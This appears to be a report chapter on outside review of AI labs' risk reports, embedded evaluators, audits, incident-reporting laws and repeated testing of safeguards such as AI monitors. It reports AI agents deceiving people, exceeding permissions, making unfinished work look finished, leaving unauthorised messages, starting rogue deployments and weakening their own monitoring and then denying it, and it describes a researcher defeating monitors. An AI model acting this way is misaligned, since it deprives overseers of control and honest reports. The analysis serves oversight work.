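METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. Over about ten weeks, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of test data, and written answers to questions. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

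METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's conclusions about monitoring might be overconfident, because the model might act on bad aims without writing them down. Anthropic also improved its report by fixing many of the issues METR raised. This is partly why an earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9.

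METR relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. To check the answers about its assumptions, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

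A company acting in good faith can also be mistaken. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have missed the problem if it had accepted the first answer.

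In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But about two months earlier, an early version of the model had caused one of the four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and nobody discovered that incident until August. METR's statement about public use may still have been true, but the clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed. METR had recommended in October that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, because an outside reviewer can't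 consider an incident that the company doesn't know about.

METR was most critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It used the report and confidential evidence from its March review, including five passages missing from the public sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions about that report. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its "very low" rating. The section relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The section also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

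METR agreed with the rating because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. So a correct rating can come with a poor argument, and an assessor should not reuse that argument for the next model just because the reviewer accepted the rating.

These reviews did not cover the screening for biological weapons. METR reviewed the arguments about sabotage and automated research, and even the February report had not considered the gap in screening on the contractor platforms. METR's agreement on the other risks was therefore no evidence that the screening was on.

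### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

METR agreed with the main risk rating in all three reviews. The value of that agreement depends on how often METR would also agree with a wrong rating.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of sound ratings but also accepts half of unsound ones, because the evidence needed to reject them is missing or redacted. If an assessor is 80% confident that a rating is sound before the review, then out of 100 such ratings, the reviewer would accept 76 of the 80 sound ones and 10 of the 20 unsound ones. Acceptance therefore raises the assessor's confidence only from 80% to 88% (76/86), while rejection lowers it to 29% (4/14).

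A reviewer who cannot see a flaw is equally likely to agree whether or not it exists, so their agreement should not change the assessor's confidence. Detailed criticisms are often more useful because they identify the claims an assessor should discount.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how companies used AI internally, a broader scope than reviewing one model at its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored those models.

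METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try something harmful) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It then wrote a private report for each company and published confidential information only with the companies' approval.

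METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The evidence on motive was mixed. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power.

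The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it could fail under attack. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic defeated some of the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because monitors can read their planning, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes too. That is a good reason to give monitoring some credit while models still need to plan in writing.

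In October, METR questioned Anthropic's confidence in its monitors after reading documents and asking for evidence. But someone later had to attack the monitors to show how they could fail.

#### Limits on METR's independence

The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published.

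However, any company could have left the project without METR telling the public until that company approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't rule out that another company took part and withdrew. The four companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may not have affected its main conclusion, but they make the report less useful for deciding how much credit to give, since an assessor needs to know how well a particular company's monitoring works.

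The report was also out of date in some respects when it appeared. METR finished its assessment on March 16 and published the results on May 19, a week after OpenAI's agents had begun leaving one another unauthorised messages. METR expected the danger to grow within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now use the company's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). But it can't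 veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

Redaction can still hide a lot. Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern.

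METR described the important redactions in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The extra access led to a significant disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

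#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and only has authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with close personal ties to a client.

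The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. The select-agent programme can suspend a laboratory's registration, but METR can't stop a training run. It can only publish its concerns, and it needs Anthropic's continued cooperation to learn about the next problem. Despite its closeness to the company, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments. Its reports are useful evidence, but an assessor should not treat its presence as a safeguard that can stop harm.

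#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the safeguards around them and whether OpenAI would notice.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

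The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

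| Evaluator | Access | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo must confirm what staff tell it before publishing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

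The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because many of the failures in 2026 happened before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't learn whether the most advanced models had the worst results.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though they might not know what it was.

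In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

#### Timing and scope

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

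Evaluators inside a company can watch for such problems only while they are there. About ten weeks passed between the first unauthorised messages from OpenAI's agents and the day OpenAI connected them to the break-in. A six-week visit starting on a random day of the year would have about a 31% chance, (6 + 10)/52, of overlapping with those ten weeks, and a four-month visit would have about a 52% chance. If the visit did overlap, the evaluators would still have to look in the right place.

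GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. It proposes starting with at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment.

Those are sensible priorities after the escapes of 2026, but a team that covered only those areas could still have missed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on platforms for outside contractors. The danger there was human misuse, not a misaligned agent. To find such a gap, an auditor could start by listing every place where people can use a model, then check which safeguards are running in each. The company's own risk report is a poor source for that list because it may leave out the places where safeguards are missing.

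### The auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

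- **By December 31, 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before anyone had tested its safeguards. The auditors may also start a month before the standards exist. If each company then writes its own standards, an auditor might confirm that two companies comply even though one has much weaker safeguards.

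The accord could still bring outside scrutiny to companies that have had little of it, such as Nvidia and SpaceX, neither of which took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline would face public criticism but no penalty under the accord.

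An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may also worry that harsh findings will lose it the next contract. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes that worry, but the evaluator still depends on the company for access and may find it hard to fund a large team.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for far more testing than a small nonprofit can do. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI is safe. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

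A more basic difficulty is deciding what auditors should verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that could be proved true or false. For instance, an auditor can't test whether monitoring provides "moderate" reassurance, because nobody has defined the word. A testable claim would be that monitoring covers every internal coding session and that staff stop at least nine in ten staged attacks before they cause damage.

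## Can a safeguard's real performance be verified?

A safeguard that passes an audit may stop working a week later, so verifying its real performance requires repeated testing. Someone has to record the results and adjust the safeguard's credit toward a lower risk rating when those results change.

### Why an untested safeguard loses credit

Engineers call a periodic check for hidden faults a proof test. As with the gas alarm in the earlier example, a fault goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between tests. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate of λ per year, and a technician tests the safeguard every *T* years and repairs any fault immediately, the fraction of time the safeguard is off is therefore

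**average unavailability ≈ λT/2**

Suppose an AI monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100 while running, but also switches off once every two years on average, perhaps after a software update, and nobody notices until the next test.

| Time between tests | Share of time off | Harmful actions missed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07% | 1.1% | 94 |
| One week | 0.5% | 1.5% | 68 |
| One month | 2.1% | 3.0% | 33 |
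| One year | 21% | 22% | 4.5 |
| No test in three years | 48% | 49% | 2.1 |

The approximation is too high for the two longest intervals, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/λT. The monitor's quality while running is the same in every row. With no tests, the monitor has a 78% chance of being off by the end of the third year, and its credit at that point is only about 1.3.

A test also has to be able to find the fault. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, considers a shut-off valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. A full test every four years gives an unavailability of 0.032. Adding a quarterly test that moves the valve part of the way cuts this to 0.015. But the partial test can't show whether the valve closes completely, so even hourly partial tests would leave an unavailability of 0.014. Rausand and Lundteigen,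 in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the general formula, in which *c* is the share of faults that the routine test can find and *T′* is the time between full overhauls:

**average unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT′/2**

Suppose four in five faults crash the monitor program, and the rest leave it running but receiving no data. A weekly check that the program is running finds only the crashes. If only a yearly review finds the other faults, the monitor is not working about 5.4% of the time, and its credit is 16 instead of 68. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a hidden fault of this kind on its contractor platforms. A monthly test message on every platform would probably have exposed it within a month.

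*Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls it "overly optimistic" for many applications to assume that tests reveal every hidden fault, because realistic tests of a chemical plant are often impractical or dangerous. AI developers have less excuse for skipping realistic tests, since they can easily send a harmless imitation of an attack through a monitor.

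HSE also warns that its arithmetic suits only safeguards that rarely have to act, because tests are meant to reveal a fault before the safeguard is needed in a real emergency. If an agent attempts something harmful ten times a year, about ten attempts will occur between yearly tests, but only about 0.2 between weekly ones.

### Undercover tests at airports

Proof tests look for faults in equipment, but finding out whether equipment, staff and procedures work together requires a staged attack. In 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives and banned weapons through US Transportation Security Administration checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed the figure to officials briefed on a confidential report. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then searched him missed the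 fake bomb taped to his back.

Taken at face value, the checkpoints earned a credit of 1.04 (70/67). Seventy trials are enough to show that the credit was low, since the 95% upper limit on the share of attempts the checkpoints stopped is about 11%, which would still give a credit of only 1.12. If the checkpoints had stopped all 70 attempts, the rule of three would support a credit of only about 23. A short series of undercover tests can therefore show that a safeguard is bad but not that it is excellent.

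In the TSA's defense, a former head of the agency had described its undercover testers in 2013 as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. But Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible for what were apparently the same 2015 tests, testified in *TSA* that ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training carried them out. The results were consistent across eight airports of different sizes.

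The TSA also replied, in a statement that Techdirt's *TSA* quotes, that the tests covered only a "discrete segment" of its defences. Roth answered that they covered the whole checkpoint, including technology, procedures and people. Both can be true. The tests measure how often checkpoints fail, and an assessor could still give separate credit to intelligence work that stops attackers before they reach the airport.

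Repeating the tests can also show whether spending has helped. The inspector general tested checked baggage screening in 2009 and again in 2014. In between, the government spent about $550 million on equipment and training, but the later tests found no improvement.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have a much better record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks in which a trained team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors judged the defence effective in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, a total that includes a fuel facility. In another exercise the attackers destroyed only part of their target, and in the other two the defence failed. Between 2018 and 2025 it failed eight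 times, and never more than twice in a year.

Two failures in 33 exercises give a credit of about 16, or between 5 and 6 at the 95% limit. But the plant knows each exercise is coming. NRC staff spend a week at the site planning the attack, and the plant then has two weeks to prepare and to challenge any scenario it considers unrealistic. A separate shift of guards protects the site while the exercise team fights the mock attackers, whose numbers, weapons and tactics stay within limits the NRC has set in advance. The results therefore measure how well guards perform when they expect a particular kind of attack, which is probably better than they would perform in a surprise attack.

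Even so, the NRC reports that the exercises keep revealing weaknesses that inspectors could not easily see in security plans. Plants also fix the deficiencies inspectors find, so the tests improve the safeguard as well as measure it.

The tests may soon become less independent. In 2025 the industry's lobby group asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, plant owners proposed a similar self-assessment decades ago. The change will save money, and plants may know their own weak points best. But the NRC now guards against conflicts of interest partly by using an independent attacking team and writing the scenarios itself, and it does neither when it observes a plant's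 own exercise.

### How banks check their models every day

A bad result in a mock attack has little automatic effect on a nuclear plant. The NRC put all eight failures since 2018 in its lowest category of significance. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have tied the credit they give a bank's risk model directly to its past accuracy since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

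Each day, a bank's model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Supervisors count how many of the past 250 trading days had a bigger loss than estimated. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones, like a traffic light, and sets a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold against its modelled risk. The last three columns come from probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

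| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance if the true rate is 3% | Chance if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22% | 80.5% |

A bank that moves from green to red needs a third more capital for the same modelled risk, and its supervisor may ban the model. The committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would reliably pass good models and fail bad ones. About one accurate model in nine will fall in the amber zone by chance, so supervisors encourage the bank to explain its exceptions before they act.

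If a bank can't calculate its loss or the model's figure for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing an unfavorable record.

Daily trading losses provide 250 chances a year to check a model against actual results. Nobody could check operational-risk models this way, because they had to estimate losses that occur one year in a thousand. The committee abolished those models.

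### A traffic light for an AI monitor

An assessor could treat an AI monitor in the same way. Suppose a developer claims a credit of 100 and plants one staged attack in the monitor's traffic every working day, or about 250 a year. The monitor passes a test only if it flags the attack and staff respond in time. With four misses or fewer in the year, it keeps the full credit. With five to nine, its credit is 250 divided by the number of misses, or between 50 and 28. At ten misses, the credit falls to 10, the chemical industry's usual ceiling, or to the measured figure if that is lower. It stays there until the developer has fixed the problem and passed another 250 tests.

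Credit could rise in the same way. A new monitor's credit would start at 10 and increase to 100 after a year in the green zone. A major change to the agents would return it to 10 until the developer had repeated the tests with the new model.

The chances in the bank table apply here too, if the trials are independent. A monitor that actually missed 5% of attacks would keep its credit of 100 in only 1 year in 200. Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch. A monitor that missed 2%, and so should have a credit of 50, would stay in the green zone in 44% of years.

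The rule on missing data, which would count every test that nobody ran or logged as a miss, would be especially useful. With tests scheduled daily, it would have put the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms in the red zone within two working weeks.

The comparison has one large weakness. Market losses occur whether or not a bank is ready for them, but whoever writes a staged attack decides how difficult it is. A developer that wrote its own attacks could stay in the green zone by writing easy ones, so outsiders should write at least some of the attacks.

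### What outsiders would need to see

A detection rate alone is not enough to work out a monitor's credit. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of agents' activity and flags 80% of the staged attacks it sees, and staff stop 70% of the flagged attacks before they do damage. The whole system then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of attacks. That roughly halves the number that succeed, which earns a credit of 2. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift the credit only to 2.7. Outsiders need all three percentages to work out the credit, and the number of runs to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

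Developers have published some of them, mostly in occasional reports or after something went wrong.

| What outsiders need | What developers have published |
|---|---|
| Share of activity monitored | Anthropic gave a minimum of 10% of most employees' coding prompts in February 2026, and later said "most use" of its common coding tools |
| Number of runs as well as incidents | Anthropic gave 141,006 runs for its first review, but not how many had an open connection; OpenAI's 19 published cases have no matching number of runs |
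| Results of planted tests | Anthropic reported that four of five planted transcripts got through both stages of its monitoring to a human reader |
| Time to detection | OpenAI and Anthropic worked out the delays for particular incidents, from weeks to months |
| Time to shutdown | OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for responding to its most severe alerts; Anthropic said it closed one gap in 90 minutes |

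No developer appears to publish all five regularly, as a traffic-light rule would need. The shutdown figures are the weakest, because a target of 30 minutes doesn't show how often staff meet it. Surprise drills would show this, though a realistic drill might mean halting an expensive training run.

Developers also lack a common format. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that developers' newer safety practices often don't fit established risk management. Without agreed definitions, one company could say a monitor "covers" a session when it reads every action, while another could say the same of a monitor that samples one action in ten.

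### What the law makes developers report

Governments have begun to require reports of serious failures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

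Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must report within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). (The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, with similar deadlines.)

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

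- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

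New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a shorter deadline, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
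| In force | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | – | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Do near misses count? | Only as background to a serious incident | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk |

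According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a serious incident report must include any related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include near misses. But a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

Most of the failures of 2026 would probably fall outside the state definitions. Nobody was killed or injured in the break-in at Hugging Face. No model deceived anyone into switching off the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The closest match is the OpenAI agent that weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it, but OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

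American laboratories must report every release of a select agent, even if nobody falls ill. If the law had required them to report only infections, officials would have learned of 11 events between 2004 and 2010 instead of 639. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* recommends recording near misses and the root causes of accidents. AI developers could similarly report every case in which an AI agent got past a barrier or a safeguard was off without anyone knowing.

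The deadlines also depend on a developer noticing the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth cybersecurity incident, and a 15-day limit would have started only then. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to report. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to follow media reports and incident databases and to let outsiders report incidents. California also accepts reports from the public.

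California and New York exempt the reports developers submit from public-records laws, so outsiders will see little of them. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. These totals could help establish a base rate for the industry, but they can't show whether one company's monitor deserves more credit than another's.

### What measurement can't settle

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Roth accepted that the TSA had good reason to classify its test results. But the NRC publishes how many mock attacks succeeded without revealing how. AI developers could do the same, since knowing that a safeguard's miss rate was 4 in 250 would help an attacker very little.

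Gaming the tests is harder to prevent. If engineers train a monitor on the same staged attacks they later use to test it, its score will rise even if it gets no better at catching other attacks. Testers can check for this by comparing its results on old and new attacks. If it catches 95% of familiar attacks but only 60% of new ones, it should get credit for reducing undetected attacks by a factor of 2.5, not 20. Staff who respond to alerts also shouldn't know which ones are tests, or their response times will only show how fast they are when they expect a drill.

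Even an honestly kept record is weak evidence about the worst cases. A bank's model can be right about 99 days in 100 and badly wrong about the worst day of the decade, and 250 days in the green zone would not reveal the error. A monitor could likewise pass every staged attack, then fail against a method no tester had thought of and leave no record of the failure. Credit earned from staged attacks should therefore apply only to attacks of similar kind and difficulty.

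Outsiders can't run many of the systems they want to check. Anyone with an account can probe the filters on a public model, but only somebody inside the company can plant an attack among its internal agents. Embedded evaluators could do this if their agreements allowed it. Where they can't, a developer could at least file its claims with a regulator before each quarter begins, including the expected miss rate, the number of tests and every platform they will cover. Banks similarly have to forecast a day's trading losses before they know the results. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to report its results honestly, but the developer could no longer choose the most flattering measure afterwards. SB 53 gives such claims some legal force by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, although it exempts statements that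 were reasonable and made in good faith.
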